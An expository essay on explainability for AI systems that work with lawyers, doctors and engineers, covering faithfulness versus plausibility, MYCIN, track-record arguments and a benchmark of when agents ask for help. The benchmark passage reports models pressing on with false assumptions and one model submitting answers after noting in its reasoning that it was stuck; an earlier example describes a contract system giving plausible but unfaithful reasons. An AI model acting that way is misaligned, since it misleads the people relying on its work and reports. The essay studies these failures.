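# Explainability for AI that works alongside lawyers, engineers and scientists

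## What explanation means and what makes a field procedural

Explainable AI is research on how to show people why an AI system produced its output. It dates to the 1970s, when engineers built "expert systems" from hand-written rules, and it revived in the 2010s, after machine learning had produced systems that performed well but that nobody could understand. The field's terms are loosely defined. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) lists seventeen common terms that researchers use, often interchangeably, and quotes circular definitions in which something is explainable if we can interpret it, and interpretable if we can make sense of it. Loose terms do the most harm in occupations where people must show how they reached an answer as well as get it right.

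### Procedural domains

A procedural domain is a field whose members accept a result only if someone reached it by recognised steps that others can check. One test is whether colleagues would let a right answer stand if a practitioner had reached it by an improper route. A judge who tosses a coin may find for the party with the better case, but an appeal court that learned of the coin would set the judgment aside. An engineer may size a bridge girder correctly by eye, but the authority approving the bridge still wants the load calculations and a second engineer's check. Mathematicians treat a statement without a proof as a conjecture, even if it is true.

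Weather forecasting mostly fails this test, although forecasting offices do have set procedures for issuing warnings. A forecaster gives a probability of rain, and after a few hundred days anyone can score the forecasts against the weather. Forecasters can adopt whichever method scores better, even if its inventor can't say why it works, because outcomes arrive soon, often and without much dispute. Nobody can score a custody ruling that way, and a flaw in a bridge's design may not show until people are using the bridge.

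Medicine is partly procedural. Doctors keep records, follow guidelines and answer in court for departures from accepted practice, but they also recognise diseases at a glance and prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody has worked out. In *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a 2024 synthesis of interview studies, one researcher describes clinicians as "black boxes too", and some clinicians agree. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) argues that explanations of medical AI need not be exhaustive, since clinical practice already relies on limited ones. That seems right for a drug that has done well in trials, but it is less convincing for a decision to withdraw treatment, because the family will want reasons that no trial can supply.

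Even clearly procedural fields differ in what colleagues check. A mathematician may find a proof in a dream, but only the steps on the page count. In court, the judge's actual grounds count too, so a judgment won't stand if the judge took a bribe, even if the written reasons are faultless.

Two other uses of "procedural" are easily confused with the one in "procedural domain". Procedural law is the body of rules for running a case, such as those on deadlines, evidence and appeals, while substantive law fixes people's rights. A lawyer applying contract law, which is substantive, still works in a procedural domain. Procedural knowledge, in the sense Sokol and Flach take from earlier research, is "knowing how", the skill of performing a task, rather than "knowing that", the recall of facts. A procedural domain requires steps that someone can state, but people can have procedural knowledge without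 being able to state the steps, as a cyclist does when balancing.

### Four terms and one contract clause

Suppose a company's lawyer uses an AI system to review a supplier's draft contract, and the system recommends rejecting clause 14, which would require the company to compensate the supplier for certain losses with no upper limit.

An explanation tells a particular person why the system did what it did. If a system recommends that a lawyer reject a contract clause, the explanation might be that it compared the clause with the company's standard terms and found no cap on liability. A justification gives reasons why rejecting the clause is right by the standards of legal practice. For example, unlimited liability could cost the company more than the whole contract is worth. Such reasons hold whether or not the system used them, and a colleague who had never seen the software could supply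 them.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a system gets from input to output. A checklist of twelve rules is interpretable, but a large language model, for practical purposes, isn't. Transparency is disclosure. A vendor might give a lawyer the model's version number, its training data and a log of everything it processed, and the lawyer might still understand none of it. Sokol and Flach illustrate the difference with decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions. A reader can take in a small tree whole, but most readers can't reason about one with thousands of branches, even though it is just as open to inspection. In their account, explainability means reasoning about transparent information, in light of what the recipient already knows, to produce understanding.

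Other papers define these terms differently. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026), which dates from 2018, calls any explanation of a specific decision a "justification". That usage does not distinguish why the system rejected clause 14 from why a lawyer should reject it.

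### Good reasons that were not the cause

Suppose the system recommends rejecting clause 14, and the output lists the lack of a cap as the reason. The clause has no cap, and that is a good reason to reject it. But when the lawyer adds a £1 million cap and reruns the review, the system still recommends rejection. When she then deletes the supplier's name, it recommends accepting the clause. The developers had trained the system on contracts in which reviewers rejected nearly everything from that supplier.

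The explanation was plausible, meaning that its reader found it convincing, but it was not faithful, because it did not name the factors that actually produced the output. The usual form of this distinction comes from Jacovi and Goldberg. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adds that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct and still be unfaithful, if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way.

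Clause 14 does the company no harm, but the next contract does. A different supplier proposes an equally unlimited clause, the system lets it through, and the lawyer doesn't review it because they believe the system checks for caps.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly behind each answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation signals an error. Yet every highlight misrepresents how the system reached its answer. Researchers therefore need to test faithfulness separately, especially for language models, whose explanations of themselves are plausible by default, according to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024).

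Sheh and Monteath think that not everyone needs a faithful explanation. If a service robot's owner wonders why it took a longer route, Sheh and Monteath would accept an explanation that the owner can follow and that fits the robot's behaviour, even over a truer one. For accident investigation and legal compliance they want the true reason, and they warn that recipients may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they have. Similarly, the lawyer can decide about clause 14 with only a justification, but she needs to know what the system responds to before deciding whether to trust it with the next two hundred contracts.

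### Tools and collaborators

A person using a tool takes each step, notices problems and decides when to pass the work on. For example, a lawyer pastes in clause 14 of a contract, reads the tool's verdict and carries on. An AI collaborator does part of a shared task and passes work back and forth with people. It might read the whole contract overnight, rewrite six routine clauses to match the company's standard terms, notice that clause 14 conflicts with the company's insurance policy, and return that clause to the lawyer for a decision.

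*Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023), written with air-traffic control in mind, bases collaboration on shared goals and intentions. Alongside collaboration, it describes "supervisory control", in which a person starts, monitors and adjusts an otherwise automatic process. According to *A Hierarchical Framework for Collaborative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an explanation between partners covers the planned actions, how to carry them out, and who has the authority to perform them.

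Real systems can resemble both a tool and a collaborator. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts about software that reads chest X-rays. One radiologist likened it to "a friend double-checking for me". The software spots things the doctor missed, but the doctor then looks again and takes every further step, so in how the work is divided, it is closer to a tool than to a friend.

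When a system hands over finished work, the recipient has to check steps that no person watched. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) contrasts two explanations of a code change. The first, "for readability", gives a reviewer nothing to check. The second is useful because it states which duplicated code the system removed, which project convention it followed, which tests protect the program's behaviour and what risk remains.

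### The parts of an explanation requirement

A system is explainable to someone and about something, and *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) made both part of the definition. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compared four such definitions and merged them. Under the merged definition, an explanation is information that helps a typical member of a target group understand a given matter, in a given context and for a given goal. It can come before, during or after the event it concerns.

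An explanation requirement states who must be able to learn what from an explanation, when, in how much detail and how accurately, so that developers can build it and testers can check whether it has been met. In *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026), 18 software developers rated requirements that practitioners had written, some by hand and some with a language model's help. Of those written with the model's help, the one rated least useful for guiding implementation asked for explanations to make a mathematics app's interface "easier to understand". It didn't specify which parts of the interface confused people, when the explanations should appear, or how anyone could tell whether they had worked.

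Researchers disagree about how accurate an explanation must be. Leue and colleagues would define explanation so that only "provably correct" information counts. They consider this achievable because engineers can derive explanations from models of the system. That may be true for a traffic-light controller built to a specification, but nobody has such a model of a neural network trained on examples. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks and kinds of input instead. Theirs is the workable standard for learned systems, but a requirement based on it must specify how much faithfulness is enough.

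For example, a doctor might have a patient with months of fatigue, weight loss and dizziness. Software reads the patient's written record, which shows low sodium and high potassium, and suggests adrenal insufficiency, a failure of the glands that make the hormone cortisol. A requirement for that doctor might read as follows.

| Part | For the doctor reading the suggestion |
|---|---|
| Recipient | The treating doctor, who knows medicine and not machine learning |
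| Question | Why adrenal insufficiency in this patient, and not a side effect of his blood-pressure tablets? |
| Timing | With the suggestion, before treatment starts; also stored for later review |
| Level of detail | The few findings that counted for and against, the degree of certainty, and the kinds of patient on whom the developers tested the software |
| Standard of accuracy | Removing a named finding from the record must change the estimate by a stated minimum, and no unnamed item may matter more |

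*Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a 2025 systematic review, found that clinicians are more interested in single cases than in how a model works overall. They want to know which features affected the result, how certain it is, and what similar cases looked like. A radiologist in Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong's study did not want deep algorithms, "just where the answers come from".

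The table includes storage because the designers of an AI system must decide beforehand what to store, as *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) points out. A doctor who gave no reasons at the time, by contrast, can usually reconstruct them from memory if a patient sues.

American law already contains a partial requirement of this sort. Some software for clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets them. One condition is that the software must be intended to let the clinician "independently review the basis" of a recommendation and so not rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, however well it explains its recommendations. The law firm Frier Levitt lists what the agency recommends disclosing: the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs,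 and a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. According to the National Law Review, the agency will also consider how urgent the decision is when judging whether a clinician can carry out the review.

The accuracy row is meant to catch explanations that are medically sound but misstate what produced the suggestion. Suppose a colleague had already ordered a cortisol test, and that order in the record influenced the suggestion more than the sodium or potassium did. If the explanation cited the blood results, the doctor would take the suggestion for a second opinion when it largely repeated the colleague's suspicion.

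Not every output needs a full explanation. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a 2026 interview study, one nurse saw less need for an explanation when AI advises which bed to give a patient than when it diagnoses pneumonia in someone who might have another lung disease. Another thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior ones.

### One output, four questions

Several people besides the doctor have a claim to know about that suggestion. The developer wants to know whether the software works as intended, and would treat the influence of the test order as a fault to fix. An auditor asks which version ran, on what data, who accepted its advice, and whether its errors affect some patients more than others. The patient needs a plain-language explanation of what the result means, how sure anyone is of it, whether it changes the options, and what to do if it looks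 wrong.

These groups can want conflicting things. Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, followed 112 developers and clinicians designing a clinical system together. The developers aimed for a model they could interpret, while the clinicians wanted clinically plausible results. A team that satisfied only the clinicians could ship the cortisol explanation above without anyone noticing its defect. Patel (2026), in *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs*, found a similar range of needs outside medicine by asking 26 people, including drivers, pedestrians, lawyers, first responders and developers, about the same crashes of Tesla's Autopilot into stationary emergency vehicles. Their questions ranged from what the car had perceived to how its designers had trained it.

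Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, give evidence that tailoring explanations to each professional group is not enough. They interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had built or used AI systems, for 23 minutes on average, and compiled a "Playbook" of what each role wants to know. Lawyers, for instance, wanted to know a system's biases, assumptions and limits, and to understand it well enough to explain it to clients. But nearly all the interviewees had held more than one role, and people in different roles often wanted the same thing. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they got. More asked about the data going into a system than about its inner workings, and many preferred trying out inputs, or questioning a trusted engineer, to reading a prepared explanation.

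The sample is small and leans towards military and intelligence systems, so the proportions shouldn't carry much weight. The reluctance is still informative because surveys tend to miss it. Obaidi and colleagues note that people tend to say yes when asked whether they would like an explanation, since the drawbacks don't come to mind.

Hoffman and colleagues also noticed that their interviewees spoke more often about other people's need to understand a system than about their own. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (2026) likewise argues that a physician who uses medical AI must tell the patient what its recommendation rests on, and why the physician followed or rejected it. The physician therefore needs an explanation that still makes sense when repeated to the patient.

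## The argument that an AI collaborator must explain itself

A physician who follows an AI's recommendation may have to defend it to the patient, and perhaps later to a hospital inquiry. The main argument for explanation starts from people in that position. It has four premises:

1. Someone must answer for the joint result.
2. A person can answer only for what they can check or have independent grounds to trust.
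3. In procedural domains, people check a result through its steps, because outcomes come late, rarely or never.
4. An AI's partner cannot see its steps unless its designers make it show them.

If all four premises are true, an AI collaborator in a procedural domain must explain its steps to the people it works with. The builders of expert systems were already acting on much of this reasoning in the 1970s.

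### What doctors asked of rule-based programs

MYCIN, a Stanford University program, advised physicians on treating infections with antibiotics. It reasoned with if-then rules that its builders had collected from medical experts. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) reports that the original program could print an English translation of the rule it was working on, which helped programmers find bugs but did not give users enough explanation. The builders then added two commands, WHY and HOW.

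*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows how MYCIN responds to the commands WHY and HOW. When MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, the physician can type WHY. The program prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It then lists what it has already established, such as that the organism is rod-shaped, and the rule it is trying to apply. The rule is that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence, rated 0.8, that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up a level and explains why the program needs the category. HOW moves down, to how the program established one of the listed facts, and the program prints the rule it used and the strength of the evidence. When the physician asks about the result of a laboratory stain, it prints "You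 said so" and the number of the question. This answer is useful because it reminds the physician that they supplied part of the reasoning and may have typed it wrongly.

Physicians in one survey were willing to tolerate a computer consultant that was sometimes wrong, but they wanted it to explain its decisions. In *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate fifteen possible demands on such a program, on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked second to last, at −0.45.

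The same doctors turned down several other attractive features, so a habit of saying yes to any offer of an explanation can't account for the whole result. The sample is a bigger worry, because 85 of the 146 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and only 41% of the other physicians approached returned the questionnaire. Shortliffe had also helped to build MYCIN's explanation facility. Because the physicians rated each demand separately, their answers don't show how much accuracy they would have given up for an explanation.

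*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) identified a gap in MYCIN's answers. Swartout worked on a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In the spring of 1979, he had medical students and fellows run it and ask questions aloud. The program could answer questions about its method, such as how it calculated its target for the amount of drug in the body. But when one user asked why anyone would want to reduce the dose temporarily, Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.

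The program couldn't answer because it did not contain the reason, which is that high calcium, like digitalis, makes the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms. If a patient's blood calcium was above 10, the program set a "factor of reduction" of 0.75, and its trace (the record of the steps it had executed) reported exactly that. The programmer had needed to know the reason, but the program could run without it, just as a cook can bake a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

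Southwick gives another case, from William Clancey's work on MYCIN. One of the system's rules was not to prescribe tetracycline to children under seven, because the drug discolours young children's teeth. A doctor needs to know that reason to tell when to set the rule aside, for example when a child's life depends on the drug.

A trace of executed rules is about as faithful as an explanation can be, but it contains no justification. Swartout addressed this with XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advisory program itself. XPLAIN derived each step from medical facts and general principles, such as giving less of a drug when something in the patient makes its side effects worse, and it recorded each derivation. When a doctor asked why, XPLAIN answered from that record, so its justification was the real reason the step was in the program. Nobody can keep such a record for a neural network trained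 on examples, because no programmer chose its steps.

Southwick argues that an explanation should give the user enough understanding of a conclusion to take responsibility for acting on it or to refute it. He warns that some explanations leave users satisfied with a conclusion but no better able to challenge it.

### Who answers for the result

Someone must presumably answer for the joint result, but it is often unclear who. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) was written for the research community around AAMAS, a conference on software agents. It points out that people can be supervisors, operators, peers or bystanders to an agent, and adds that these roles help determine both what a person is accountable for and what they can observe. A person may be accountable for work they did not see, as when a supervising lawyer answers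 for edits that an agent made overnight.

Mirsky and colleagues also find that people who hand long tasks to agents usually specify the result they want much more clearly than who may make which decisions along the way. Someone who asks a personal assistant program to organise a busy week may be glad if it moves a routine appointment but furious if it cancels an important meeting. Connecting more agents and tools does not settle who is responsible for which part.

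Making a person responsible for everything a team of humans and AI does settles who must answer for it, but doesn't by itself put that person in a position to answer. Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues take this approach in *Explaining Explaining*, designing robots as assistants to humans who bear ultimate responsibility for what the team decides and does.

Another response to the argument is that a company can take responsibility for an AI's work without understanding how the AI produced it. A software company could promise to compensate any client who loses money through a badly reviewed contract, and an insurer could price that promise from past losses without knowing how the software works. That is enough for many products, but not where colleagues or the people affected expect reasons, as they do in every procedural domain. For example, an engineer can't get a bridge approved by promising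 to pay damages if it collapses.

### Trusting a record instead of the steps

People rely on many things they have never checked step by step, and in 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used this point to defend opaque medical AI. As *The Deception of Certainty* recounts his argument, doctors used drugs such as aspirin and lithium for years without knowing how they worked, while some treatments based on a causal theory turned out to be mistakes. One of London's examples is radical mastectomy, which surgeons long preferred on the theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, a tested record is better evidence than a persuasive mechanism, and a general preference for simpler but less accurate models is a "lethal prejudice".

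*Diffused responsibility* applies London's argument to a "digital tumor board", software that supports decisions about cancer treatment. If London is right, clinicians and patients may not need to know how the software reaches its conclusions, as long as it is accurate and takes the relevant medical facts into account.

London's objection is consistent with the premise that people can answer only for what they can check or have independent grounds to trust. A good track record is an independent ground, so explanation isn't the only way to satisfy the premise. But establishing a track record requires enough known outcomes to check the system against. Researchers can compare a chest X-ray program's readings with thousands of later diagnoses, but they have no such check for custody rulings. London also limits the argument to fields where causal knowledge is patchy, and contrasts medicine with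 structural engineering, where experts understand the causes well and can explain their decisions.

Even a good record is evidence only about the question it came from. London discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It ranked patients with asthma as safer than average, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment kept them alive. The predictions were accurate, but a hospital that used them to decide who could go home would have endangered people with asthma. London concludes that developers should validate a system for one exact decision and that nobody should use it for any other. That is good advice for a hospital buying a single-purpose program, but it is much harder to follow with an AI collaborator, which may get a task that nobody had thought of when its developers tested it.

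A track record also shows how often a system is right, but not which of its answers are wrong. Suppose a contract-review system has been right 95% of the time, and a lawyer gives it two hundred contracts. She can expect about ten mistakes, but the record doesn't help her find them. An explanation might, if she could see that the stated reason doesn't fit the contract. Experiments are needed to test whether people actually use explanations this way, and Mirsky and colleagues note that explanations do not consistently improve what people and AI achieve together.

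Other critics accept that the system is reliable but still object. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that physicians who can't explain a decision to the patient give less effective and less respectful care, even if the AI's results are sound. *“Just” accuracy?* similarly argues that procedural fairness in allocating scarce medical resources requires explainability as well as accuracy. A patient who loses an intensive-care bed to someone else can still have a complaint even if the system performs well on average. These objections are the hardest for London to answer, because better validation would not remove them.

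*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* offers a more practical reply, that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box, and that this preference is reason enough for designers to take interpretability seriously. This is fair, since an accurate system helps nobody if doctors ignore it. But the argument depends on clinicians' current preferences, which might change as they get used to the software.

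### Which steps people need to see

The premise that outcomes come late, rarely or never is truer of some tasks than others, even within one profession. A programmer can test a code change in minutes but may wait years to find out whether other people can maintain it. Mathematicians can have a computer check every step of a formal proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

A bigger problem is that "steps" can mean either the steps by which the AI arrived at a result or the steps that show the result to be right. An engineer who checks the load calculations for a girder doesn't need to know how another engineer, or a program, chose its dimensions. If the calculations are correct, the girder is strong enough. In that situation the AI must give its partners a justification, which it can do without revealing anything about its own workings.

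Law is different, because a judge's actual grounds for a decision also matter. If software contributed to those grounds, a justification written afterwards would not be enough. It also would not help anyone decide how much work to let the system do unchecked.

The argument's usual conclusion is therefore too broad. An AI collaborator in a procedural domain must give its partners something they can check, and a justification is often enough. It must give a faithful explanation where the field requires the actual grounds for a conclusion, or where its partners plan to rely on its work without checking it.

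### People are black boxes too

London also applies the demand for explanation to the people who make it. A clinician's judgment draws on associations that the clinician can't fully inspect and colleagues can't see at all. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* likewise calls the human brain a "black box" whose owner explains decisions by rationalising them afterwards. Doctors have made such decisions for millennia, and if patients accept them, refusing them from software looks like a double standard.

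*AI in Cardiac Imaging* replies that people can question a human decision-maker about the parts of a decision that matter to them. This was a good answer when the software was a network that took in a scan and produced a score, but it is weaker now that language models will respond to any follow-up question. Answering questions helps only if the answers are connected with the decision. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a fluent rationale can make people more likely to accept a recommendation without identifying what it was based on. They want users to be able to find an assumption, challenge it, and see how the challenge changes the conclusion. A conversation with a program or a surgeon fails that test if nothing the person asking says can change the conclusion.

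A better reply is that procedural domains don't take people at their word either. Courts publish reasons and hear appeals, and engineers need a second signature, partly because nobody can directly observe a colleague's reasoning. It would be odd, then, to cite human opacity as a reason to exempt an AI from these procedures.

The double-standard objection succeeds against the demand that an AI give a complete account of its computations, because no profession asks its members for a complete account of what went on in their brains. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* defends even approximate explanations, which outside software constructs after the event. Critics fault these because they only approximate the system's reasoning, but the article argues that they can improve users' working understanding of a system and help clinicians justify decisions they made with its help.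 However, an approximation has to be good enough for its purpose, and some researchers reject approximations when the purpose is working alongside a machine.

### The argument from coordination

People who work together act on guesses about what their partners will do next. When a guess turns out wrong, they need to know why before they can carry on. This is a second argument for explanation, and it would apply even when nobody has to answer for the result, as with a household robot looking for lost keys.

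Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, describe a robot that patrolled a public boardwalk near Los Angeles and advised people not to litter. When a fight broke out, a bystander pressed the robot's buttons to call the police, but the robot did not call them and continued its patrol. Arnold and colleagues suggest it might have told the bystander what its job was, which rules kept it on its route, and that only an authorised city official could redirect it. This explanation would not have stopped the fight, but the bystander would have known at once to find help elsewhere.

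Explanations also let a partner tell one kind of failure from another. If a robot drops a tool, its gripper may have slipped, or it may have wrongly believed that someone told it to let go. The partner should check the gripper in the first case and repeat the instruction in the second. *A Hierarchical Framework for Collaborative Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point about failed plans, where an explanation can show whether the system had an incomplete picture of the situation or had made a false assumption.

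This view of explanation is older than collaborative robots. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) cites a 1999 definition of an explanation as a statement meant to correct a misunderstanding or reconcile differences. Researchers have since developed this idea into a method called model reconciliation, which selects what to explain by comparing the person's model of the task with the system's.

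Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, go further and treat thinking itself as shared. They draw on "distributed cognition", the theory that reasoning takes place through the exchange of information among people and tools rather than in one person's mind. A physician who learns why a system recommended an unusual treatment may revise their view of both the patient and the software. On this account, explanation is part of the work, and a system that can't explain itself is a poorer partner even when it makes no mistakes.

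Arnold and colleagues concede that for some joint tasks, being predictable matters more than being able to explain. A warehouse robot that always stops for pedestrians can work beside them for years without explaining anything. This limits the argument from coordination, which supports explanations when expectations fail or when the AI is about to do something its partner wouldn't expect, but not constant explanation.

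Where the argument applies, it sets a high standard of accuracy. Arnold and colleagues reject reconstructed rationales for robots that share space with people, and insist that explanations describe the system's real causes, purposes and rules. An explanation of what a robot has just done also implies what it will do next, so a comforting but false one will lead the partner to expect the wrong thing again. The robot's real workings are therefore most of what matters to someone standing next to it, whereas someone checking a girder calculation doesn't need to know how the program really works.

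### How the need changes with autonomy

Rosenfeld and Richardson claim that the need for explanation depends on how closely the person and the system cooperate. At one end of their scale, a robot that a human operates remotely is an extension of the operator, so there is nothing to explain. At the other end, they see no need for explanation from a system with full control, particularly when the reason for its decisions is obvious. They call explanation critical for many of the systems in between, which support a person's task, such as tutoring programs and medical decision aids. They also describe an intermediate level of need, where an explanation is useful but the system works just as well without one.

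Nirenburg and colleagues come close to the opposite view. They accept opacity in a system that reads X-rays, as long as experts know its reliability and weaknesses well enough to fit it into their own work. They call such a system "orthotic" because it supports a professional's skill as a brace supports a limb. They object to opacity when a system runs autonomously in a critical domain. Blackman, reviewing the debate in medicine, similarly concludes that the case against autonomous black boxes is compelling but doesn't extend to every medical AI that lacks explainability.

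Separating the two arguments for explanation resolves much of this disagreement. The need for coordination disappears at both ends of the scale, because neither end has a partner whose expectations could be wrong. The need for someone to answer for the result disappears only at the remote-controlled end, where the operator chose every step, and is greatest at the autonomous end, where nobody watched any of the steps. Rosenfeld and Richardson measure need mainly by whether the system performs well with its user. They recognise that lawyers and regulators may also require explanations, but treat this as secondary. Their example of an autonomous system that needs no explanation is a low-stakes program that makes recommendations by a well-established method. It would be harder to say the same when the stakes are high, as with a program that decided who received a kidney.

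The tolerance for opaque assistants is also conditional. Chan would let physicians use a black box as a "co-pilot", much as a writer uses a spellchecker, if they can confirm its accuracy for themselves. (Chan's other exception is for patients in dire straits.) A spellchecker meets this condition because a writer can judge each suggestion at a glance. An AI that revises a long contract meets it only in part. If it rewrites six clauses, the lawyer can compare them with the originals, but to confirm that the other clauses needed no changes, she would have to read the whole contract, which is the work she wanted the AI to do.

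A system's place on the scale can also vary within a single job. Mirsky and colleagues observe that a system may have one degree of authority when it gathers information and another when it analyses it, makes a decision or acts. The contract system is close to autonomous when it rewrites routine clauses, so the lawyer needs a record of those changes that she can audit later. When it finds that clause 14 conflicts with the company's insurance policy, it has no authority to settle the matter, so before she decides anything, she needs to know which terms conflict and why the system stopped.

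## Explaining why the AI needs outside help

When the contract system returns clause 14 to the lawyer, it has to send a help request, a message explaining what an AI cannot settle alone, why, and what it needs from someone else. "Please review clause 14" barely qualifies as one. A better request would explain that the clause sets no limit on liability, that the company's insurance excludes unlimited liability, and that the lawyer must choose between renegotiating the clause and buying more insurance.

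To send the better request, the system must detect that the clause and the policy conflict, decide that the conflict deserves the lawyer's time (a misspelt street name would not), and describe it well enough that she can act without rereading both documents. A system can have one of these abilities and lack the others. For example, software that flags forty clauses a night detects many possible problems but leaves the lawyer to decide which ones deserve her time.

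*Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2021) surveys research on teams of people and AI. It finds that researchers study whether people understand the AI when it helps them, but focus on the cost, quality and availability of help when people help the AI. This leaves a gap, because a person giving help also needs to understand the system asking for it.

### Five reasons for asking

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, sort the gaps in a task's instructions into three types. Information can be missing, as when someone asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. A request can be ambiguous, as when someone asks about the Middle East, because people disagree about which countries it includes. A request can also contradict itself, as when someone asks about schools in northern California but names southern ones.

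In all three cases, someone else knows something the AI doesn't. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds two other reasons to ask a person for help. The AI may lack the authority to make a decision or an ability, such as acting in the physical world.

| Reason for asking | Example from the contract | What the lawyer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A clause refers to a price list that nobody attached | The price list |
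| Ambiguity | Her instruction to "tidy up the payment terms" could mean the wording or the deadlines | What she meant |
| Contradiction | Clause 14 leaves liability unlimited, and the insurance policy excludes unlimited liability | Which of the two should change |
| Lack of authority | A lower price is on offer if the company commits to three years | Approval or refusal |
| Lack of ability | One appendix is a handwritten site plan that the system can't read reliably | A reading of the plan |

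A lawyer who is told only that the system is "unsure about the appendix" may send the same file again, which helps if the file was missing but not if the system can't read it. Lack of authority differs from the other four reasons because it doesn't involve doubt. The system may be certain that three years is a good deal and still have no right to accept it.

Tang and colleagues tested their scheme with 32 people, who planned trips or outlined stories with an AI. In one version the AI ran the work and called on the person for particular judgments, and in the other the person led, as in an ordinary chat. They report better results with the first version, and less effort for the person on tasks where AI is usually stronger. But the versions differed in whether the AI could call on the person at all, so the comparison can't show how much it helps for the AI to explain why it needs the person's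 judgment.

### Noticing the gap

HiL-Bench (Trinh et al., Scale AI, April 2026) tests whether AI agents ask for help when they should. Its 300 tasks come from two existing test sets. Half are repairs to real software projects, and half are questions in English that the model must turn into database queries. Annotators removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each task. This created 1,131 gaps, or "blockers", of which 42% were missing information, 36% ambiguous requests and 22% contradictions. Each blocker had to have a single correct resolution that the model could neither look up nor guess.

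The model can question a simulated colleague, another language model that holds the list of blockers. If a question targets a blocker, the colleague returns the stored answer. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question".

Most of the gaps appear only during the work. Trinh and colleagues gave the model Claude Opus 4.6 a description of each database task. It found 11% of the blockers without access to the database and 61% when it could explore it. A round of questions before work starts would therefore miss most of them.

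To score the asking, Trinh and colleagues combine two proportions. Precision is the share of the model's questions that target a real blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of precision and recall is low if either one is low. A model that resolves four of five blockers by asking fifty questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%.

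The table compares how often models passed when they were given every answer in advance with how often they passed when they had to decide whether to ask. A pass means at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Database: full information | Database: must decide to ask | Database: Ask-F1 | Software: full information | Software: must decide to ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
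| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The models could do most of the tasks and could ask for help, but they rarely resolved every blocker. They did worse on software tasks than on database tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about common programming practice that they fill a gap with the usual solution, even when the project needs an unusual one.

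The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom asked questions and mostly went ahead on false beliefs. Gemini asked more on the database tasks, but many of its questions were too broad. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. This is the best evidence that noticing a problem and acting on it are separate abilities. The percentages are rough because a language model sorted the more than 3,600 failed attempts.

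Models can be trained to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with 0.3 points for each question that addressed a blocker, deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a final reward for the share of blockers found. Its questions and pass rate improved on tasks it had not seen. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of things to ask about databases.

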